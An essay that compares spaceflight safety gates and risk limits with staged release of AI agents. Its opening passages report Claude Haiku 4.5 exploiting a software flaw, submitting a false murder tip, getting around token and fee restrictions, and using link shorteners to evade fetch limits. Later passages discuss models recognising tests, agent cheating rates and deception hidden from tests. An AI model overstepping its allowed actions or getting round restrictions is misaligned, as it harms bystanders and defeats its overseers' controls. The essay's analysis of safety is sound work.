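An agent can affect strangers even when no customer is using it, whereas an empty capsule in orbit endangers few people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.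 Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

One case began late in the evening of 18 July 2026, after Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

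Anthropic had tried to prevent harm by prohibiting specific actions. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A technical block on sending anything to a website would have stopped the tip even if no one had foreseen that Claude might get involved in a murder inquiry.

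Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic described the effects of all these cases as minimal. That is a fair description of what happened, but in Philadelphia the spam filter did more to limit the effects than Anthropic's controls did. NASA's reviewers would have graded the case by its worst credible result, such as detectives questioning an innocent person.

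Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Engineers watching an uncrewed capsule usually learn within seconds that a valve has stuck, but Anthropic took more than two months to find the problem, even though it had a record of what Claude had done. OpenAI took at most half that time to go from Astra's first warning to its release.

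Anthropic found that most of the cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. It is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

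The suspension protects strangers but makes the tests less realistic. A copy of a website might lack the broken link or confusing form that leads an agent to try something odd, so the agent would first meet such problems while working for a customer. Demo-1 avoided this trade-off because it could fly in space without hitting anyone. AI developers could partly avoid it by paying some organisations to let agents work on their live websites. The organisations would know about the trial in advance, as the station's crew knew that Dragon was coming, and would have a phone number to call.

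Anthropic could also restore access in steps. An agent might first read live pages, then fill in forms for a person to check, and finally submit forms on sites whose owners had agreed. The second step resembles Artemis II's day in Earth orbit, since the agent does most of the task while turning back is still easy.

### Is internal use the safe stage?

In spaceflight, the early stages expose fewer people than the later ones, but with AI an early stage can be more dangerous to outsiders. This is because staff may be using a model that nobody yet understands well, with fewer restrictions than customers would have, as in the Hugging Face incident.

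Employees can also give an agent access to things few customers could offer, such as the company's source code or the systems used to train its next model. If an agent altered those systems, the damage could spread to later products before anyone outside the company had used the agent. Customers can complain to the developer or switch to another product, but outsiders may not know that an internal model exists.

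Starting with staff still makes sense, because they can recognise strange behaviour and the company can withdraw an agent from them in minutes. But before internal use begins, the developer should ask who outside the company could be affected, even if nobody is supposed to be.

Haiku 4.5 shows another weakness of stages based only on who is using a model. Anthropic had released the model to the public in October 2025, nine months before the false tip, so it had already passed through every stage. Anthropic itself was now testing it again, on a new task. Under a gate based on what an agent could reach, unrestricted access to random websites would have counted as a new exposure, even though the model was already public.

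### Does the model know it is a test?

A capsule behaves the same way whether it carries astronauts or sensors, but an AI model may behave better, or just differently, when there are signs that it is being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's assessment of Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios. The model often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

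Evidence from every early stage is weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested. It may behave well in a sandbox because it recognises the sandbox, and the developer could mistake that for readiness. Staff trials and records of what the agent does for its first customers help because they involve real work. But the agent could also harm real people in those later stages, so the controls on it should not depend on its having behaved well in tests.

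### When a release cannot be reversed

NASA can ground a fleet, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can similarly switch it off. One of the main advantages of releasing an agent in steps is that the developer can return to the previous step when a problem appears.

Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded a version, the company cannot recall it and can only correct the next one. Users may also remove the model's safety training or connect it to tools the developer never tested. Vetting the first customers does little to limit exposure if one of them can share the weights.

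Open weights let a hospital keep its patients' records on its own computers, let outside researchers study the model closely, and let customers keep using it if the developer stops offering it. But a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published. This matters little for most models, which are too weak to do much harm, but a great deal for one that might find serious flaws in well-defended computers. The developer could first run such a model on its own computers, where it can still limit access, and publish the weights only after a long period without serious problems.

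The developer can reverse only its own part of a release, not the effects of what an agent has already done. If an agent has sent a hospital's records to the wrong people, switching it off will not recover the records.

### What Waymo can show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has released its AI system in one kind of place at a time. It tested its cars with safety drivers before running them without. It began driving employees on Phoenix freeways in January 2024 and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, freeway rides were available in five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

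California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. It can also limit which roads a permit covers. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents had occurred in May and that they continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. The new restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

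Waymo then paused freeway rides for customers in its other markets too. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists, and that its taxis still carry passengers on city streets. In effect, only the freeway service went back a stage.

Waymo's own analyses show that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that record mostly describes ordinary streets, because the public had been riding on freeways for only a year when the pause began. A car that is excellent on streets can still fail to recognise a closed lane at freeway speed. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction incidents, and the DMV acted without waiting for an injury.

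A regulator could restrict agents in a similar way. If a shopping agent began submitting false information to government websites, the regulator could block it from those sites while still letting customers use it to shop. The developer would need to know which sites the agent visits and be able to enforce the block. OpenAI's experience in July suggests this is harder than keeping a taxi off a freeway, because an agent might find a way around the block, such as a link-shortening service.

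Harms are also much easier to count for taxis than for agents. Driving has a natural unit, the mile, and long records show how often people crash. A crash usually happens in one place, leaves damage and involves someone who knows about it. Nobody has comparable figures for how often human assistants send misleading emails or misread spreadsheets. The victims of an agent's mistake may never learn that an agent was involved, and one wrong line in a spreadsheet could affect a company's decisions for years.

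An error rate per action is also a problem, because an agent might run 10,000 searches and make one bank transfer, and the rate would give each search the same weight as the transfer. Counting errors is more practical for an agent with one job. The wholesaler could count wrong payments per 10,000 invoices and compare the result with its clerks' record. Someone could check a random sample each week, since some mistakes would not lead to a complaint. The agent could start by paying suppliers the wholesaler has paid for years, with new ones added later.

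A general agent would need a separate count for each kind of work, because good results in one would be weak evidence of good results in another. Even then, the developer would learn about some failures late. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a taxi that tried to pass a police traffic break in California, and a video of it that spread online. Nobody filmed Claude filling in a form in Philadelphia, so a mistake there could take longer to come to the developer's attention.

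## How much risk to a crew is accepted, and can a limit be set for agents?

Flying in stages limits how many people a new spacecraft can kill, but NASA must also decide how much risk to the crew it will accept. For commercial missions to the space station, it accepts at most an estimated 1 in 270 chance that a mission kills or permanently disables someone aboard. NASA calls this chance the loss-of-crew probability. According to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*, the limit covers launch, 210 days at the station and re-entry.

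Launch and re-entry also have separate limits of 1 in 500 each. According to an interview published by Boing Boing (2011), NASA did not want a company to perfect the ascent and neglect the descent. In the months between, small meteoroids and debris can also damage the heat shield. Two risks of 1 in 500 add up to about 1 in 250, which exceeds the overall limit of 1 in 270, so a capsule has to beat at least one of the separate limits to leave any room for the risk from debris.

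### How analysts arrive at such a number

NASA uses probabilistic risk assessment, which a NASA training presentation (2016) reduces to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Analysts describe each accident as a chain of events and estimate the chance of each event. They multiply the chances within each chain, then add the results across chains.

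Suppose a rocket fails on 1 launch in 100, and the capsule's escape system fails to save the crew 1 time in 10. The chance of losing the crew during launch is then 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that debris destroys the capsule on 1 mission in 600, and re-entry kills the crew on 1 in 1,000. The total is roughly

1/1,000 + 1/600 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1/273,

so the capsule just passes.

Analysts build each of these numbers from smaller calculations. To estimate how often the rocket fails, they work back through its engines to individual pumps and valves. If an engine stops only when two valves stick, and each sticks once in 1,000 flights, both will stick once in a million flights, provided that no shared cause makes both stick. The rates for the parts come from ground tests, past flights and similar equipment, and from expert judgement where there is little data.

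One poorly known number can decide whether the capsule meets the limit. Few crews have needed an escape system, so the 1 in 10 figure is partly a guess. If the true figure is 2 in 10, the total rises to about 1 in 214 and the capsule no longer meets the limit. Bayt's rules for deep-space systems therefore require analysts to account for uncertainty and use the mean of their estimates, so they cannot pick the most favourable one. Under both these rules and the IAASS standard for commercial spacecraft, a calculated probability is not proof of safety.

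Boeing's Starliner, for example, met NASA's risk requirement on paper but was not ready for routine flights. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* reported that NASA's safety advisers doubted that either Boeing's or SpaceX's capsule would meet the limits. But according to GAO, the US government's audit office, NASA recorded in August 2019 that Boeing had met the 1-in-270 requirement, and in March 2020 that SpaceX had. Starliner's flight tests then revealed helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute problems. NASA's inspector general, in the audit *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, does not expect NASA to certify the capsule before 2027. No crew has died in a Starliner, so the risk estimate could still be right.

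### What the Shuttle's managers expected, and what happened

Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

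NASA lost two crews in 135 Shuttle flights. If the risk of losing the crew had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The history of rocketry gave little support to the managers' confidence. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. Most of those rockets carried no crew and got less care than the Shuttle, but a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have made the Shuttle about 9,000 times as reliable as the average rocket.

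In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, written as the programme ended, NASA's Hamlin (2011) used what engineers had learned in 30 years of flying to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, and put the risk of the first at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the same method would have given about 1 in 42 without knowledge of the two accidents. If each of the early flights had carried a risk of 1 in 10, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the new estimates are somewhat too high.

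Hamlin also found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights because nobody had fixed the main causes. The risk dropped substantially only after accidents had exposed those causes. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. Likewise, completing a million uneventful tasks does not make an AI agent's next task safer, and an update made for an unrelated reason could make the agent more dangerous.

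Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. They put the ratio at 4 to 10 for nuclear reactors and about 10 for the early Soyuz family of rockets, which Soviet engineers developed in a hurry. The American Delta had almost no gap, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

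They recommend adding a margin for dangers that analysts have missed or underrated. With a factor of five, a capsule would need a calculated risk of 1 in 1,350 for its real risk to be 1 in 270. The right factor for an AI agent is unknown. If a new model has new abilities, it also has new ways to cause harm. A margin closer to that of Soyuz would then be more prudent, even though a developer might argue that the model resembles Delta because it builds on the last one.

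### Higher limits for the Moon

NASA accepts much more risk on missions to the Moon. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives the risk threshold for the first Artemis landings as 1 in 30 for the whole mission, including 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon. NASA has no way to rescue a crew stranded there.

| Mission | Loss-of-crew figure | Kind of figure |
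|---|---|---|
| Apollo missions to the Moon | 1 in 10 | Inspector general's comparison |
| First Shuttle flight, 1981 | 1 in 12 | Estimate made 30 years later |
| All Shuttle flights | 2 in 135 | Record |
| Shuttle near retirement, 2011 | 1 in 90 | Estimate |
| 210-day commercial mission to the station | 1 in 270 | Contract limit |
| First Artemis landings | 1 in 30 | Threshold |

Even official figures for the same mission can differ. The inspector general's report puts the risk of a commercial mission to the station at 1 in 200, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026).

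The limits differ partly because NASA bases them on what it thinks engineers can achieve. Under Bayt's rules, a programme usually starts from the record of similar systems and may add a margin for uncertainty. This approach makes sense for astronauts, who know the odds and want to go, but it would be a poor way to protect strangers from an AI agent, because a developer with unreliable technology could ask for a looser limit.

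NASA declined to give a risk figure for Artemis II. Before Artemis I, it had estimated a 1-in-125 chance of losing the capsule, according to Wattles in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. The rocket had flown only once, and John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said of such numbers, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean." He also noted that NASA's models rank debris in space as the biggest danger, whereas the last two disasters both began during launch.

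### A stricter limit for people who never chose the risk

US launch rules are much stricter about people outside the vehicle. The FAA allows a launch to give any one member of the general public at most a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury. That is about 3,700 times stricter than NASA's 1 in 270, and it also counts less severe injuries. The FAA also limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among everyone on the ground to one per 10,000 launches, so 100 launches a year at the limit would kill or seriously injure about one person a century.

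An unreliable rocket can meet these limits. Honeycutt said that new rockets have historically succeeded on about half of their first flights. If such a rocket flies over the ocean and would hurt an average of one person per 5,000 failures, the expected number of casualties per launch is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The company can meet the limits by choosing a good launch site and stopping the rocket if it strays. An AI company could likewise protect strangers from an unreliable agent with a technical block, like the one that would have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia.

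For agents, limiting the risk to each person is not enough. Suppose an agent phones 5 million patients a year about their prescriptions. A one-in-a-million risk to each patient would mean an expected five deaths or serious injuries a year. To keep the expected total to 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk to each patient would have to be no more than 1 in 50 billion.

The second limit would probably ban the agent, even if the receptionists who used to make the calls hurt 20 patients a year. The patients never chose to deal with an agent, but they would benefit if it were safer than a receptionist, whereas people under a rocket's path usually get little in return for the danger. A fair limit for agents should therefore allow more risk, but only when the people at risk are the ones who benefit. It should not make this allowance for an agent that phones strangers to sell them insurance.

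One reasonable rule would limit the risk that all uses of an agent add to any one bystander to one in a million a year. A public body, rather than the developer, would set a separate limit on the total risk to all bystanders. Both limits should cover a year because an agent has no launch to count. If each task counted as a launch, the FAA's limit on total risk per launch would allow 1,000 casualties a day at ten million tasks a day.

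Casualty limits would do nothing about a stolen identity or an emptied bank account, so those harms would need limits too.

### How much testing can prove

A company can try to show that it meets a limit by testing, but the number of tests grows quickly. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

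(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show by flights alone that the risk is below 1 in 270, a capsule would therefore need about 3 × 270 = 810 flights without losing a crew. NASA OIG counted 12 crewed Crew Dragon missions since 2020, and at that pace 810 would take about four centuries. Twelve safe missions are weak evidence, because a capsule that lost its crew on one flight in five would still have about a 7% chance of completing them. NASA therefore has to rely on its analysis and on tests of the parts.

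AI developers have an advantage here because they can run the three million tests needed to show that an agent's rate of harm is below one in a million without risking a crew. But if customers gave the agent ten million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would mean ten harms a day, or 3,650 a year. To show that the agent would cause no more than one a year, the developer would need about 11 billion tests without a harm. A single harm in n tests would raise the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need even more tests.

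The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer makes three million test invoices by changing the names and amounts on 300 templates. If the agent handles every copy of a template in the same way, the developer has in effect run only 300 tests, which can show at best that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

The bound also fails if the tests do not resemble real use. Testing an agent on tidy invoices, however many, does not establish what it will do with a photograph of a crumpled one or an email from a criminal posing as a supplier. The agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Running the same tests again would not help with any of these problems.

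### Attempts to set numbers for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss limits that would work more like NASA's. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They think such limits are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check. They advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

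The European Union's code of practice takes a similar middle course. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers of risk, based on a model's capabilities and, if it wishes, on risk estimates. It must also leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The code does not set a maximum probability of disaster, so two companies could follow it and accept very different risks.

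A limit on risk needs to specify both the size of a harm and how often it is allowed to happen, as NASA's limits do. OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, specifies only the size.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) try to apply NASA's method of calculating risk to AI. They ask assessors to trace how an AI system could lead to harm, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

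The food wholesaler could attempt a small version of this. Suppose its agent tries to pay a ruinous sum to the wrong company once a year. The bank's check misses 1 such payment in 25, and the clerk misses 1 in 10 of the rest. If these failures are unrelated, the chance that a mistake closes the firm in a given year is

1 × 1/25 × 1/10 = 1/250.

The owner might accept that, much as an astronaut accepts a similar risk. The warehouse staff, who would lose their jobs, might not.

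The firm could measure how often the checks fail by sending false payments through them. The harder problem is that an agent, unlike a stuck valve, may look for a way around a restriction. The chance that it gets past the bank's check then depends on how capable and persistent the agent is, and could rise after an upgrade even if the bank had changed nothing. Until someone can estimate that chance, the 1 in 250 figure covers only unintentional errors.

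### Cheating rates and forecasts of extinction

Some AI safety figures are measurements. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

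These results are useful for comparing models, and a buyer might reasonably ask why one agent cheats more than 70 times as often as another. But they are not equivalent to a loss-of-crew probability, because they count instances of cheating, not the harm it causes. One agent might skip a dull check on a spreadsheet, while another might falsify a safety test. The results also come from 25 chosen scenarios, and agents may cheat much more or much less often in customers' work.

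Other figures concern the worst possible harm but rest on judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate covers systems that nobody has built yet and the decisions of many companies and governments, so a reviewer cannot use it to decide whether to release a particular agent.

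A loss-of-crew figure describes a specific vehicle on a specific mission, and engineers can dispute each step in the calculation. To turn Gray Swan's rates into a comparable figure, a developer would need to know how often cheating leads to harm in a particular job. Hubinger's estimate would need a sequence of events, each with a probability, that others could examine.

### A reliability engineer's complaint

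MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, makes the most direct comparison with industrial safety. MIRI is a research institute whose staff have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The essay estimates that a well-run refinery routinely accepts at most about a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. That is roughly an average American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash.

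The essay then uses a median estimate of 5–10% for the risk of human extinction from AI, taken from a 2023 survey of experts. It contrasts this with a threshold from the Second World War, when the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Compton's number became public through a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, so it may never have worked as a formal limit.

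The comparison is rough, as the essay acknowledges. The survey covers total risk from a whole field, whereas a refinery's assessment covers only its own risk for one year. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI. Someone who thinks AI could cure most cancers might accept more risk than a refinery manager, though it is hard to see why they should get to accept it for everyone else.

The essay's stronger argument is that companies should disclose their residual risk, the risk that remains after all their protections. The author knew of no major AI lab that had published anything close to a concrete estimate. A company that calls its protections sufficient has in effect accepted some remaining risk, and outsiders cannot judge that decision without knowing roughly how large the company thinks the risk is.

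MIRI's essay also gives a reason to be careful with measured rates. Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. If a developer trains a model to pass tests for deception, the model may learn either to be honest or to deceive without getting caught. The measured rate of deception would fall either way, but in the second case the developer would have turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

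### Is a disputed number better than none?

The Shuttle managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure sounded precise but was misleading, because it made the Shuttle look about 1,000 times safer than the working engineers believed it was. An AI company could produce an equally reassuring figure by choosing favourable assumptions, and it would have more reason to do so if a regulator used the figure as a pass mark.

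However, the managers were probably just as confident before anyone wrote the number down. Once it was written down, Feynman could compare it with the engineers' estimate and show how implausible it was. Other early estimates also disagreed, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 35. NASA should have recognized from such a large disagreement that it did not understand the vehicle well enough to treat it as routine.

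An AI company could publish a range for the chance of a disaster, the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would change the estimate. A range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would be too wide to certify a model, but it would be more honest than the word "sufficient". Independent assessors could make their own estimates and find out which assumptions explain any difference.

A risk estimate that is too uncertain to serve as a pass mark can still determine who makes a decision. NASA has reporting thresholds for deep-space missions, and its Administrator must be told if the estimated risk reaches one. An AI company could similarly require its board to decide on any release whose estimated risk is above a published level. The company might still underestimate the risk, so the rule should also apply when the range of estimates extends above that level.

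Rough numbers can also help people choose between precautions. The wholesaler does not know whether its agent will attempt a ruinous payment once a year or ten times a year. Either way, if better training halved the share of these payments that the clerk misses, it would halve the risk to the firm.

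## Why have spaceflight's safety gates failed, and are AI developers failing the same way?

While NASA's managers estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, engineers were collecting evidence that one part did not work as designed. The Shuttle's boosters arrived at the launch site in sections, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them.

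### How damaged seals became normal

Each joint had a second ring behind the first, and the Shuttle had returned safely, so NASA kept flying. More damage turned up on later flights. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as they had seen so far and still seal the joint. NASA took this as a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed, arguing that a new bridge has no safety factor if a crack runs a third of the way through one of its beams, because a sound beam does not crack under its normal load.

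The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. After each flight, they reviewed the damage to the O-rings, compared it with what they had accepted before, and wrote down why they considered it safe to continue. When the damage got a little worse, they accepted that too. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for every flight that followed.

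On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. The rubber rings that sealed the booster's joints stiffened in the cold and were slower to fill gaps, and the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. But the engineers' temperature data covered only flights with damaged rings. Those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather, so the data showed no clear pattern.

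The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Heat had damaged rings on all four of the coldest flights, but on only three of the other 19 whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 1/253.

NASA's managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' advice against launching, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later testified that the company had found itself trying to prove that the boosters would not work, when it normally had to prove that they would. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

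NASA lost Columbia in 2003 after a similar history. Its rules did not allow foam to fall off the fuel tank and damage the orbiter, but cameras had recorded falling foam on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because crews kept coming home, NASA came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. That January, foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the crew was in orbit, but managers refused. The orbiter broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

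Both Shuttles had passed their flight readiness reviews, but the people in charge of those reviews had slowly changed what counted as a pass.

### Starliner flies before anyone finds the cause

NASA reformed its safety organisation after each accident. But in 2024 it put two astronauts aboard Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had a fault nobody fully understood.

Starliner first flew in December 2019, with no one aboard. A coding error made it fire its thrusters at the wrong time, and it used so much fuel that it could not reach the station, as Aerospace America recounts. Boeing planned a second flight for 2021, but stuck valves kept the capsule on the ground. It reached the station in May 2022, though three thrusters failed in the service module, the section behind the cabin.

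Thrusters had also failed on the first flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that tests before that flight had shown the thrusters could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. They therefore had no proven margin against heat.

NASA and Boeing investigated both flights. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, said the investigations often stopped short of the direct cause, treated a problem with a fix, or accepted it as an unexplained anomaly. Some of the diagnoses were wrong. In May 2023, SpaceNews reported a warning from Patricia Sanders, chair of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, that NASA should not fly a crew until it had reduced the risks or accepted them "eyes wide open". NASA formally accepted the thruster risk, but its investigators later found that the agency had misjudged how serious the overheating was.

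Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a stay of one to two weeks on the space station. As they approached the station, the capsule's software shut down five thrusters because the pressure inside them was outside its limits. Starliner could no longer move forwards and had only weak control over where it pointed. Controllers and crew got four of the five working again, and the capsule docked. The investigators praised the decision to continue, because backing away or going straight home might have made the thrusters worse.

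The thrusters sit together in enclosures called doghouses, where heat builds up. The same heat could disable several thrusters, so the spares gave less protection than they would have if thrusters failed independently.

Two other findings concerned the return journey. Seven of the eight manifolds that distribute helium through the service module leaked. NASA's rules also required the propulsion system to tolerate two failures during the engine burn that brings the capsule out of orbit, and it could not. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that this flaw had been in the design since early development, and that nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch. By then, the capsule had already flown twice without a crew.

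NASA sent Starliner home empty that September. On the way down, a thruster in the cabin section failed, leaving only one to control one direction of movement. If that one had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home in a Dragon in March 2025, 286 days after they left.

### Forty-one months from a launch

In a report NASA released in February 2026, investigators identified three root causes, all in how NASA and Boeing managed the work. NASA had supervised the contract so loosely that it did not know the capsule well enough to judge it. Boeing had not made sure that its subcontractors' parts worked together in real flight conditions. NASA's commercial crew programme had put the success of its two suppliers ahead of technical rigour.

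The last of these is awkward because NASA had a good reason to want two suppliers. Dragon could bring Wilmore and Williams home when Starliner could not. But NASA wanted the backup of a second supplier so much that it took more risk to get it. People find a safety argument for going ahead harder to resist than a commercial one.

The launch schedule made things worse. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. A team that expects to launch in the spring will not start a year-long redesign, even if the launch then slips to the autumn and again to the following spring. According to Central Florida Public Media (2026), Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". An AI company that releases a new model every few weeks is always within six months of a launch.

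While the astronauts waited in orbit, managers and engineers argued over whether Starliner could bring them home. Some staff felt that NASA was having to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One compared opposing the programme's leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, later contrasted working to prove that Starliner was safe with ruling it out until engineers knew that the failures wouldn't recur.

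Interviews are imperfect evidence here because people who lost an argument before a failure may remember it differently afterwards. But the investigators conducted 66 interviews, and the evidence for the months of schedule pressure and the missing failure tolerance does not depend on anyone's memory.

NASA also deserves credit for making the safer choice in the end. In late 2024, the safety panel praised the decision-making as inclusive, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA’s Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies*. By December 2025 the panel was more critical, arguing that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after the docking, which would have made clear who was responsible for the decision.

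### A mishap, 21 months late

When NASA released the report, it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers damage of more than $2 million or an unexpected loss of control. The cost was about 100 times the $2 million threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Challenger and Columbia were also Type A mishaps, but Isaacman cautioned against comparing Starliner with them.

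Isaacman blamed both Boeing and his own agency for the botched flight, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The investigators had finished their report a month before he took office, so their findings probably don't reflect any bias he might have towards SpaceX, Boeing's rival. He had flown on SpaceX's Crew Dragon twice as a private astronaut.

In June 2026, an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG) found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of parts that had already flown. NASA OIG also found that NASA had a contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator but did not exercise that right, so it never fully analysed failures that had occurred in the simulator. The auditors criticised the 21 months NASA took to classify the mishap, which they blamed partly on ambiguous rules. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner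 under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists the auditors' six recommendations, which include withholding payments to Boeing until NASA certifies the capsule. NASA accepted all six.

Spaceflight Now reported that by then NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the flight's 28 anomalies. They had also rewritten the rules on who makes which decision during a mission.

The cause of the thruster failures was still unknown in February. By October, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026), engineers had concluded that heat was turning some of the oxidizer, the chemical that burns the fuel, into vapour before it reached the combustion chamber. The valve's poppet seals had also swollen into the flow because of a design and manufacturing defect that the heat made worse. Boeing has added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away, and changed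 the software so the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered the thrusters' temperature by about 55 °C.

NASA and Boeing plan to fly Starliner with cargo but no crew in December 2026 or January 2027, with January the more recent target. If that goes well, they hope to fly astronauts in mid-2028, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). But Boeing is still redesigning the poppet and expects to have the new one ready in time for the crewed flight, not the cargo flight. Unless Boeing finds a way to try it in space before then, the new poppet will first fly with astronauts aboard.

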